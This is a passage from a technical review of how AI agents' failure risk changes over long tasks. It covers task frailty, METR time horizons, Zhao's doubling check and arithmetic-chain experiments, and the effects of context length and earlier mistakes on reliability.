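An agent can get the same result in every run of a task partly by chance. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, point out that an agent with success probability q gets mixed results (at least one success and one failure) in r runs with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each run, it will succeed in all of its first ten runs about 35% of the time. In the five collections of runs they studied, between 22% and 41% of model-task pairs had mixed results.

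They also show how easily task frailty can be mistaken for information about an individual run. One agent solved a task from the Django web framework in nine of ten runs and another Django task in only one of ten. A program that scored each run by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would rank a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 90% of the time across the 20 runs, counting ties as half. Among runs of the same task, it would do no better than chance because it would give them all the same score.

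On one large collection, a predictor of this kind scored as high as 0.945 on the same scale without examining any run. Monitors that read the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model. The scores improved later in the run and were higher for weaker agents. Either most failing runs go wrong after their early steps, or the damage is not yet visible in those steps.

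Shen and colleagues detect hidden damage in a run by restarting the agent many times from saved points and counting how often it goes on to succeed. They did this for 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved. In each run, the chance of success starts at the task's normal success rate and ends at zero. It may fall sharply when the agent adopts a wrong idea, before any error message appears. In all 47 runs, they found a point after which the chance of success was almost certainly below 15%.

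A fixed frailty describes a run well only if the damage occurs early, because a run that goes wrong at step 20 was not frail at step 1. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested whether a single early mistake, meaning a tool call off the task's standard path, is enough to make a run fail. The runs that left the path early had already been following it less closely before their first wrong call. The paper concludes that agents drift gradually instead of failing through one bad decision. The result could also mean that some runs are frailer than others from near the start.

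### How much tasks of the same length vary

Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can differ widely in how hard they are for AI. In Moss's model of METR's data, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the human times.

A spread of this size could by itself explain the shape of METR's curves. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, frailty is lognormally distributed across tasks, and a one-standard-deviation increase in difficulty multiplies the hazard by 4.7. The 80% horizon is then about 18% of the 50% horizon, close to the one-fifth ratio in METR's original paper. A Weibull curve through the two horizons has a k of about 0.66, although k is 1 within every task.

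Nguyen and Fithian divide the variation further, modeling difficulty as dependent on how long the task takes a human, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and the task itself. Runs of the same task by the same AI model can be correlated beyond what these factors explain, because a model may often fail at a task that other models of similar ability usually complete. Part of the frailty is therefore specific to the pairing of model and task, so an operator cannot assume that jobs one model handles safely will be safe for another.

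### Why one curve gives only a lower bound

Zhao worked out which hazards within tasks could produce a given curve of success against task length. In the model, the chance of completing a particular task of length t is exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The frailty Z varies between tasks but has the same distribution at every length. The pooled curve S(t) is the average of this probability over Z.

A log-logistic curve, the type METR fits, can come entirely from tasks with constant hazards if its slope β is at most 1. The case β = 1 is easy to check. If the tasks' hazard rates λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T_50, then averaging exp(−λt) over them gives

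S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T_50)

which is exactly the log-logistic curve with β = 1. For a 50% horizon of five hours, the pooled hazard falls from 0.2 per hour at the start to 0.1 at five hours, although every task's own hazard is constant. When β is below 1, the rates have to be more widely spread.

A constant hazard is only one of the possibilities. Zhao proved that a within-task shape k can produce a pooled log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k ≥ β, and a pooled Weibull curve with shape κ if and only if k ≥ κ. Very short tasks set this limit. As task length t approaches zero, the probability of failure cannot shrink faster than t^k, however the frailties vary. On the log-logistic curve, it shrinks like t^β, so a k below β would produce more failures on very short tasks than the curve allows.

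In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the pooled Weibull fit had a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models. More precise estimates of the pooled shape would therefore not show whether Ord is right that the hazard declines during a task.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a quick check on whether the hazard rises. On a log-logistic curve, β is at most 1 if this ratio is no more than a quarter. If the ratio is above a quarter, k is greater than 1 in Zhao's model, so the hazard rises. If it is below a quarter, the hazard could be constant, falling or rising. However, the estimate of β can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. For GPT-5, it was 1.11 on METR's original tasks and 0.79 on the enlarged suite.

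### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can narrow the range of possible shapes. If two runs of the same task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that one run completes an equally frail task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

Pr(both runs succeed) = S(2^(1/k) t)

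With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. With a Weibull shape parameter of k = 2, it is only as hard as succeeding once on a task of 1 hour 25 minutes. The more often the two runs have the same outcome, the higher k must be.

For a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, the chance that both runs succeed at the 50% horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

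| Within-task shape k | Hazard within a task | Equivalent length for one success | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 2.38 times | 0.33 |
| 1 | constant | 2 times | 0.36 |
| 2 | rises | 1.41 times | 0.43 |

One run per task would give exactly the same curve in all three cases. With two runs, the differences are small. Distinguishing k = 1 from k = 2 with 80% power would take about 420 tasks at the 50% horizon, each run twice. METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths, but most have more than two runs, and an analysis can combine results from different lengths.

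Researchers can test whether the hazard rises or falls with task length without assuming a Weibull curve. Zhao showed that if the average hazard never increases with length, succeeding twice on a task must be at least as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If succeeding twice is easier, the average hazard must increase over at least part of the range.

Repeated runs of a task isolate only the frailty that those runs share. If only some runs of a task are frail, the hazard for that task still falls as the frail runs drop out. A k below 1 for individual tasks would therefore not show that any single run becomes less likely to fail as it continues.

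### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's original data and to the larger January 2026 release. The analysis covered models with at least 60 tasks attempted more than once, which left 33 models in the original release and 20 in the newer one. Zhao called a model "frontier" if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many frontier models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1, out of those with a usable estimate.

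| Data used | Original release | January 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no usable estimates | 0 of 6 |

No model's interval for k lay entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses. The data therefore show no clear sign of a falling hazard within tasks, though they do not rule one out. When all eligible tasks are included, the data suggest a rising hazard for most of the frontier models. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the newer release, k was about 2.8, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.8.

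In the newer release, however, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also fell. Across all eligible models, the median k was about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with measured times and 1.0 with estimated times. Pooling different kinds of task could explain this. Long tasks more often have estimated times, and if those tasks are unusually hard for their stated length, combining them with shorter, measured tasks makes the hazard seem to rise faster. Zhao considers this and errors in the human times as explanations but could not confirm either.

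The results also depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot verify.

| Assumption | What happens to k if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are independent | A shared fault makes runs agree, so k looks too high |
| Difficulty varies equally at every task length | k can be too high or too low |
| A log-logistic curve describes success against length | The size of the error is unknown |
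| How often METR reran a task did not depend on its difficulty | k was too low in both of Zhao's examples |
| Human times are accurate | Random errors in the recorded times make k look too low |
| The early part of a long task is as hard as a short task (the prefix assumption) | k does not describe how risk changes during a task |

Runs launched together could share a server fault, for instance. Zhao found no more agreement among runs launched together than among runs from different batches, but the test was weak and would have detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Overturning the results for the frontier models in the newer release would take a correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model.

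Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which casts doubt on the log-logistic assumption. This may matter little for the frontier models. When Zhao dropped all tasks shorter than eight minutes, nine of the ten intervals in the newer release still lay above 1.

Another analysis implies similar values of k. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the original release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. In Zhao's model, this ratio equals 4^(1/k), which gives a k of about 1.6 in both cases. Both analyses use the same METR runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

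### The pooling-artefact paper

An anonymous 2026 conference submission, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached much the same conclusion. According to Zhao, the paper uses repeated runs to estimate the distribution of task frailty without assuming a particular formula for it. After this correction, the Weibull shapes for METR's data are above 1.

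The paper also identifies an important limit of such corrections, which remove frailty only if its distribution is the same for short and long tasks. Suppose that longer tasks are also harder from the first minute, so that a task of length t has a hazard t^b times as high throughout. Its cumulative hazard is then proportional to

t^b × t^k = t^(k+b)

so the corrected estimate measures k + b instead of k. If k is 0.7 and b is 0.6, the hazard falls during every task, but the corrected shape is 1.3.

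A corrected shape above 1 can therefore mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they work, or that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents from the start. Zhao proved that if a model that satisfies the prefix assumption also fits the data, final results alone cannot separate these explanations. The second explanation is realistic, because models in Zhao's experiments did worse on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task. To separate the two, researchers need a record of whether each run was still on course at fixed points before the end.

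## Measuring failure risk inside a single run

Success rates on tasks of different lengths don't show when in a run an agent fails. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. These rates fit a constant hazard, with a fifth of the surviving runs failing every hour. But the agent might also produce them by misreading its instructions in the first few minutes, more often on longer tasks, and making no mistakes after that. Or it might work correctly until the last few minutes and then fail to combine its results. The three explanations differ in the share of runs still on course after one hour.

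| Task length | Tasks completed | On course at 1 hour: constant hazard | On course at 1 hour: failures at the start | On course at 1 hour: failures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 80% | 64% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 80% | 41% | 100% |

An agent still on course one hour into a four-hour task could therefore have anything from a 41% to a 100% chance of finishing.

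### Why final results cannot settle the question

Let P(s | c) be the chance that an agent gets the first s steps right when the task has c steps. Final results show only P(c | c), the chance of getting every step right. The prefix assumption is that P(s | c) is the same for every task length c.

Zhao proved that final results can almost never refute the prefix assumption. If success rates fall with task length, we can draw a single survival curve through them, with any values between the observed lengths as long as the curve never rises. Suppose each task is the opening part of the next longer one, and an agent's chance of surviving s steps is always the curve's height at s. This hypothetical agent satisfies the assumption and has exactly the observed success rates, whatever the real agent does on the early steps of long tasks, so no statistic calculated from final results can distinguish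 the two.

The same construction works for each task separately, as long as lengthening a task never raises the agent's chance of completing it. Repeated runs of the same task therefore do not solve the problem, although they help correct for frailty.

A higher success rate on longer tasks would refute the assumption that they only add steps to shorter ones, and so would some patterns of agreement between runs. Suppose an agent always completes half of its 24-step tasks and never completes the other half, but has a 50% chance of completing any 48-step task in each run. The success rate is 50% at both lengths, but two runs of the same task both succeed 50% of the time on short tasks and 25% of the time on long ones. If longer tasks only added steps, equal success rates would require equal agreement. However, if longer tasks make the early steps harder, success rates usually just fall faster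 as length increases, which is consistent with the assumption.

The assumption may fail for real agents. Khanal and colleagues measured the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask. The share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They attribute the increase to errors that lead to further errors. But that alone would not make the first subtask riskier in a longer task, so the longer tasks may have been harder from the beginning or had larger first subtasks.

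### Tests with dated failures

If a log records the step where each run failed, an analyst can estimate the hazard without comparing tasks of different lengths. Here are 200 invented runs of one 40-step task.

| Steps | Runs at start of block | Failures | Hazard in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 11–20 | 180 | 27 | 15% |
| 21–30 | 153 | 31 | 20% |
| 31–40 | 122 | 32 | 26% |

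The simplest test compares the hazard in the first and last blocks. The hazard is 16 percentage points higher in the last block, and the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

A likelihood-ratio test uses all the blocks at once. The analyst fits an exponential curve, which forces k to equal 1, and then a Weibull curve, which leaves k free. If L₀ and L₁ are the probabilities of the data under the two best fits, the test statistic is

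−2 ln(L₀ / L₁)

NIST's *Likelihood ratio tests* gives this example and explains that the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the exponential curve is correct, so values above 3.84 reject a constant hazard at the 5% level. For the 200 runs, the best-fitting k is about 1.5 and the statistic is about 15.

A Weibull curve can detect only an overall trend in the hazard. If the hazard rises and then falls, k may come out near 1, so the cumulative hazard is worth plotting too. Its plot bends upwards where the hazard rises and flattens where it falls (Lindqvist, 2020, *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*).

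When runs from many different tasks are pooled, a rising hazard means that the hazard rises within at least some of the tasks, because a mixture of flat or falling hazards can't rise. A falling hazard is ambiguous, because frailty (differences in failure risk between tasks) can produce it even if no individual task's hazard falls.

It is difficult to tell from real agent logs when a run failed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two people marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs and agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73. But the study found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs, because the trouble built up gradually. An analysis that needs a time for every failure would have to leave those runs out. If gradual failures tend to come late, this would understate the rise in the hazard.

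*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rises. The average appears to include steps taken after the first error, and the paper reports that agents rarely recovered from one. If so, accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard. For example, if the risk of a first error is 2% per step and every later step is wrong, accuracy averages 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over steps 21 to 30. Mittal has released the raw runs, so anyone can calculate the hazard among runs with no earlier error.

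### The doubling check

Often a benchmark cannot date each failure but can check whether a run is still on course at a few fixed points. Two such checkpoints are enough for a simple test. Under a constant hazard, surviving the second t steps is exactly as likely as surviving the first t, so

S(2t) = S(t)²

Of the 200 runs above, 76.5% survived 20 steps. With a constant hazard, 58.5% (0.765²) would have survived 40 steps. Only 45% did, so more hazard accumulated over steps 21–40 than over the first 20.

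Frailty can hide a rising hazard when the runs come from different tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks. On each of the others, it has a 50% chance of surviving 20 steps and a 15% chance of surviving 40. The hazard on these harder tasks rises, since a constant hazard would leave 25% at step 40. But in the pooled data, 75% of runs survive 20 steps and 57.5% survive 40. A constant hazard would leave 56.3% (0.75²) at step 40, so the pooled hazard seems to fall slightly.

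Zhao's version avoids this by comparing runs of the same task:

D(t) = Pr(a run survives 2t steps) − Pr(two runs of the same task both survive t steps)

In the example, two runs of the same task both survive 20 steps 62.5% of the time, the average of 100% and 25%. D is therefore 57.5% − 62.5%, or −5 percentage points, which correctly indicates a rise. The check requires independent runs, but it does not depend on how difficulty varies between tasks. It also does not need the prefix assumption, because all the runs have the same length.

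A negative D means that at least some tasks accumulate more hazard between t and 2t than before t. These tasks may be a minority, and their hazard need not rise at every step. A positive D is weaker evidence, because the check can miss a temporary rise. For example, a task with a hazard of 1, 0.2, 1.2 and 0 on four successive steps passes the check at t = 1 and t = 2, even though its hazard jumps at the third step.

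The idea predates AI agents by decades. In *Testing Whether New is Better than Used*, Hollander and Proschan (1972) tested whether a new item has the same life expectancy as a used one of any age. They compared S(x + y) with S(x)S(y) for all ages x and y, and the doubling check is the case where x and y are equal. A later test by Hollander, Park and Proschan (1983), in *Testing Whether New Is Better Than Used of a Specified Age*, considers one chosen age. An airline could use it to check whether an engine due for a compulsory overhaul is already as good as new.

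### Zhao's experiments with chains of arithmetic

Zhao tested the prefix assumption in four preregistered experiments in November 2026. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b, and has to calculate a chain of values:

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

For instance, if the current value is 3 and the next entries are 2 and 1, the next value is 7. Every value lies between 0 and 9, so each step is easy and a program can check it. The 24-step version of a chain has the same starting number and coefficients as the first 24 steps of the 48-step version.

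Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs of each chain at each length. The first three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Chains of 24 steps were too easy for gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao gave it chains of 48 and 96 steps.

In the pilot, 87% of runs (697 of 800) got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but only 72% (573 of 800) got the same steps right when it had 48. Of the 100 chains, 65 had a lower success rate in the longer version, 17 a higher one and 18 the same. If length made no difference, each chain would be as likely to do better in the long version as in the short one. Zhao simulated this by randomly reversing the signs of the differences, and found that an average difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

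The other experiments gave the same result. The table shows the drop in the share of runs that got the common steps right, with 95% confidence intervals, and the result of the doubling check in the longer version.

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Fall on the common steps (percentage points) | Doubling check, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) | −0.495 |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) | −0.525 |
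| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) | −0.632 |
| Test of the causes, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) | −0.604 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) | −0.132 |

The prefix assumption therefore failed every time. The hazard also rose within the longer runs, at least for some chains, and it rose a lot for Qwen3-8B. If hazards had been constant in the pilot, about half or more of the 48-step runs would have been error-free, but the value of D implies that at most 22% were.

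For Qwen3-8B, most of the extra errors in the 48-step task came near step 24, where the shorter task ended. With the recommended settings, the model did equally well on the first 6 steps of both tasks, and the gap was only 2 percentage points by step 18. But on steps 19–24, the failure rate was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. A hazard measured at one task length may therefore not apply to the same steps of a longer task.

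Zhao also analysed the Qwen3-8B data as if only final results were available, with one length for each chain. In the replication with recommended settings, the frailty correction from the pooling-artefact paper gave a k of 7.45 for these final results and 4.20 for the failures within 48-step runs. The estimate from final results was higher in all five comparisons of this kind. In simulations where the prefix assumption held, the confidence intervals were separated in this way in only 1 of 240 cases. The size of the gap is unreliable because the method tended to overestimate k in Zhao's tests, but its direction is what one would expect if final results mix a real rise in failure risk within runs with the extra difficulty of longer tasks.

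### Longer lists or more steps

In a longer task, the model receives longer lists and has to calculate more values. Zhao separated these two effects by giving Qwen3-8B the 48-entry lists but asking for only the first 24 values. This required an extra sentence in the instructions, so another group of runs used the same sentence with 24-entry lists to measure the sentence's effect.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
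|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More values requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total fall in percentage points | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists had the largest effect on both models. For Qwen3-8B they accounted for the whole fall, although they added only 144 tokens to the input. For gpt-oss-20b they accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more values also had a clear effect.

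The effect of asking for more values is less certain than these figures suggest. For Qwen3-8B, the replication found a fall of 3.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of the later result. For gpt-oss-20b, 69 of the 800 runs at 96 steps gave no readable answer, compared with at most 17 in any other group. Zhao counted these runs as failures. Counting all 69 as correct would reduce the effect of asking for more values to as little as 2.7 points, though the total fall would still be at least 22.8 points.

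Longer lists may make it harder for the model to find the right entry. In the replication with recommended settings, 74 of the 100 first errors on steps 19–24 of the 48-step task matched what the model would get by reading an entry one or two places away. Many of these matches are coincidences, because only ten values are possible. Across the chains run with these settings, 68% of the first errors Zhao could compare matched a nearby entry, but 38% also matched one five or six places away. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, so the longer reasoning could be the cause.

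In a further test, Zhao wrote out every calculation in full, so that no step depended on an earlier answer or required a list. Doubling the number of calculations still lowered accuracy on the first 24, but by only 3.6 points. The effect therefore doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps. It is unclear whether dependence makes the effect worse, because the answer changed with the scale Zhao used to compare the two tasks.

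### How far the experiments reach

Both models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best current ones. They worked on a single synthetic task, with no tools, files, tests or feedback from an environment. An agent that can run a test may catch an error that would ruin a chain of arithmetic. The number of steps in a chain also has no fixed relation to the human working time that METR uses. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often or by how much it fails for real agents.

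The preregistrations are also less secure than usual because only Zhao's own records show the order of events. Zhao kept dated documents and digital fingerprints of the code but did not deposit them with an outside registry. Zhao had also tried the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but dropped it because there was almost no variation between tasks to study. The versions differed only in the discs' labels, and many failures came from the same mistake at the same step.

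### What a benchmark should log

A benchmark that already runs each task several times can support these tests with little extra effort. Its designers need to choose checkpoints in advance and record whether each run is still on course at each one. They also need tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work. For example, an agent could build a program with five features in one version of a task, and the same five followed by five more in the other. The same automatic tests would check the first five features in both versions.

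| What the benchmark records | What an analyst can test |
|---|---|
| Only the final result | The prefix assumption, in the rare cases where final results contradict it |
| One checkpoint, with different tasks at each length | Whether the opening part is equally hard on average in short and long tasks |
| One checkpoint, with the same task at two lengths | Whether lengthening a task changes the early risk for individual tasks |
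| Checkpoints at t and 2t, with at least two runs per task | Whether the hazard rises within runs of that length (the doubling check) |
| The step of every failure | How the hazard changes throughout the run |

Running the same task at two lengths gives the most precise comparison, but it is not essential. Zhao randomly split the chains into two halves and used only one length for each. The test still detected the fall in all 200 random splits of the replication data, and in 76% of splits in the experiment on causes.

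The checkpoint should mark the same stage of the work in both versions, not the same elapsed time, since the agent may work at a different pace in each. The log should record temporary errors separately from the failure event. The doubling check treats a run that has failed by t as still failed at 2t, so a run that goes off course and recovers would distort it. The log should also include the input length, to separate the effect of longer instructions from that of more work, and each run's start time, to check for faults shared by runs launched together.

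## Whether steps, full context or earlier mistakes raise the risk

As a run goes on, the agent takes more steps, its context fills up, and more of its own mistakes appear there. Because all three increase together, researchers can't tell from a log which one causes extra failures late in a run. To find out, they need an experiment that changes one while holding the other two fixed.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so step 500 can be riskier than step 5 only if something in the context or the outside world has changed. If the risk per step is constant, the survival curve falls as the agent takes more steps, but the hazard stays flat. More steps can raise the hazard only indirectly, for example if the agent has more open orders to track.

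Whether earlier mistakes can raise the hazard depends on the failure event. If that event is the first mistake, they cannot, because a run that is still at risk has not made any. They can raise the hazard of a later event, such as bankruptcy. If an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps before its first mistake and on 10% afterwards, the average error rate across all runs is 7% at step 50, although the hazard of a first mistake is still 2%.

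| Suspected cause | What it predicts | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Risk rises with the work already done, even with a short and correct history | Give the agent a short, correct summary and compare early and late steps |
| More text | Risk rises with the length of the context and levels off once the context is full | Add filler without adding work |
| Earlier mistakes | Risk jumps after a mistake | Insert or remove mistakes at the same step and length |

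### Filler that adds length but no work

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a longer context can by itself lower accuracy. They placed up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information needed to solve a short problem and the question. Each problem needed only one answer, so earlier steps or mistakes could not have caused the drop.

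The researchers also checked that the models could still find the information. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In the strictest version of the test, they hid the filler from the model's attention mechanism, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed, and accuracy still fell on every task.

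| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 variables | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School maths | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Writing short programs | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Stronger models mostly lost less. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o still added variables perfectly but lost 7 points on school maths, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The paper reports a 68-point fall for Claude on multiple choice, but its Claude figures for two other tasks are identical to the decimal, so some of them are probably copying errors.

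The kind of text in a model's context can matter more than the amount. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had seen, copy the code and add the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. It never miscounted in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps.

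When Serval put irrelevant text before each new record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the text had no clear effect on copying or adding. Context length cannot explain the counting errors, because at step 100 the context was only 14% longer than in the plain runs, which later grew far beyond that length without a counting error. A shorter insertion that listed the codes already seen made the count go wrong even sooner, typically by step 18 instead of step 114.

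Khanal and colleagues found that a scratchpad that added an agent's notes to every prompt did not improve long-task scores for any of their ten models, though writing the notes also used up steps.

### Vending-Bench after the context fills

Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full context did not explain the failures in Vending-Bench, their vending-machine simulation. The agent's context was limited to the latest 30,000 tokens. They compared the average day on which the context filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. The gap between the two days varied across models, as five of the nine show.

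| Model | Context full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

The correlation between the two dates was only 0.17 across the nine models, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even a high correlation would prove little, because a model that sends few messages a day takes more days to fill its context and more days to do anything else.

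A long context could have caused the failures even though they did not cluster around the day the context filled. Suppose the hazard rises steadily from zero to 0.02 per day as the context fills over 50 days, and then stays there. About 61% of runs would fail after day 50, even though context length caused all the risk. Backlund and Petersson argue that the decline should have come while the context was growing, but that would be true only if the hazard fell again once the context was full.

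They also tested GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of memory. Agents with more memory did worse, which suggests that context length does matter. The evidence is weak because each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely, but this is a better test than the comparison of dates.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of why long repetitive tasks go wrong. At each step, a model should attend to a few relevant items and ignore the rest. If it gives the irrelevant items slightly too much weight, the small errors add up over the context, and the output becomes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is

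a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is the noise level and q is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve, with r = 0.0001, to a constant hazard that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Task length | Accuracy, accumulating errors | Accuracy, constant hazard | Hazard with accumulating errors |
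|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 0.012 |
| 200 | 22% | 40% | 0.009 |
| 400 | 6% | 16% | 0.005 |

Accuracy stays high on short tasks and then drops steeply as tasks get longer, so the hazard first rises and later falls. This hazard is measured across tasks of different lengths and may differ from the hazard within one run.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing lists, multiplication and the kind of arithmetic chain that Zhao later used. The formula fitted most tasks well, whereas a statistical model with an independent, constant risk for each output token fitted badly. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced Gemini to follow a fixed method.

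The formula assumes that the small errors reinforce each other, but its good fit does not confirm this, because a version with independent errors fitted equally well on average. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) explains similar sudden drops by interactions between errors, but notes that it assumes these interactions grow and that a standard version of its model produces no drop.

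Longer tasks in these experiments involved both more text and more work, but one result suggests that confusion between similar items matters more than length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit with its place value, multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, even though the labels added text.

### Mistakes already in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If accuracy were the same at every step, raising it from 99% to 99.9% would extend the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. But they found that accuracy does not stay constant across steps.

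The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 words a value between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its value to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. A mistake carried forward therefore counts only once, and a falling score means the model is making new mistakes.

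To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though the step number and the amount of text stayed the same. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it occurs because models learn to continue whatever pattern the context contains.

Adding errors to the history also lowered the accuracy of three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B. With a fully correct history, all three were still almost perfect at turn 100, so a hundred steps and the accompanying text had little effect on their accuracy.

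With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models reason at length before each answer, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to give the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of errors. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which could also explain the result. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

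*The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested the same idea on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. An invalid action can leave the world unchanged but add a failed attempt and an error message to the agent's history. Inserting two such errors lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points compared with matched runs. This test is more relevant to agents than the running total because the agent had to choose its own actions.

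A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval set one of the model's record counts 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

Observational studies suggest that earlier mistakes are often involved in failures. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o traced 70–90% of wrong final answers in conversations to the answering model's earlier responses. These figures cannot show how much risk the mistakes add, because they don't measure how often agents succeed after similar mistakes.

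### More steps with a clean history

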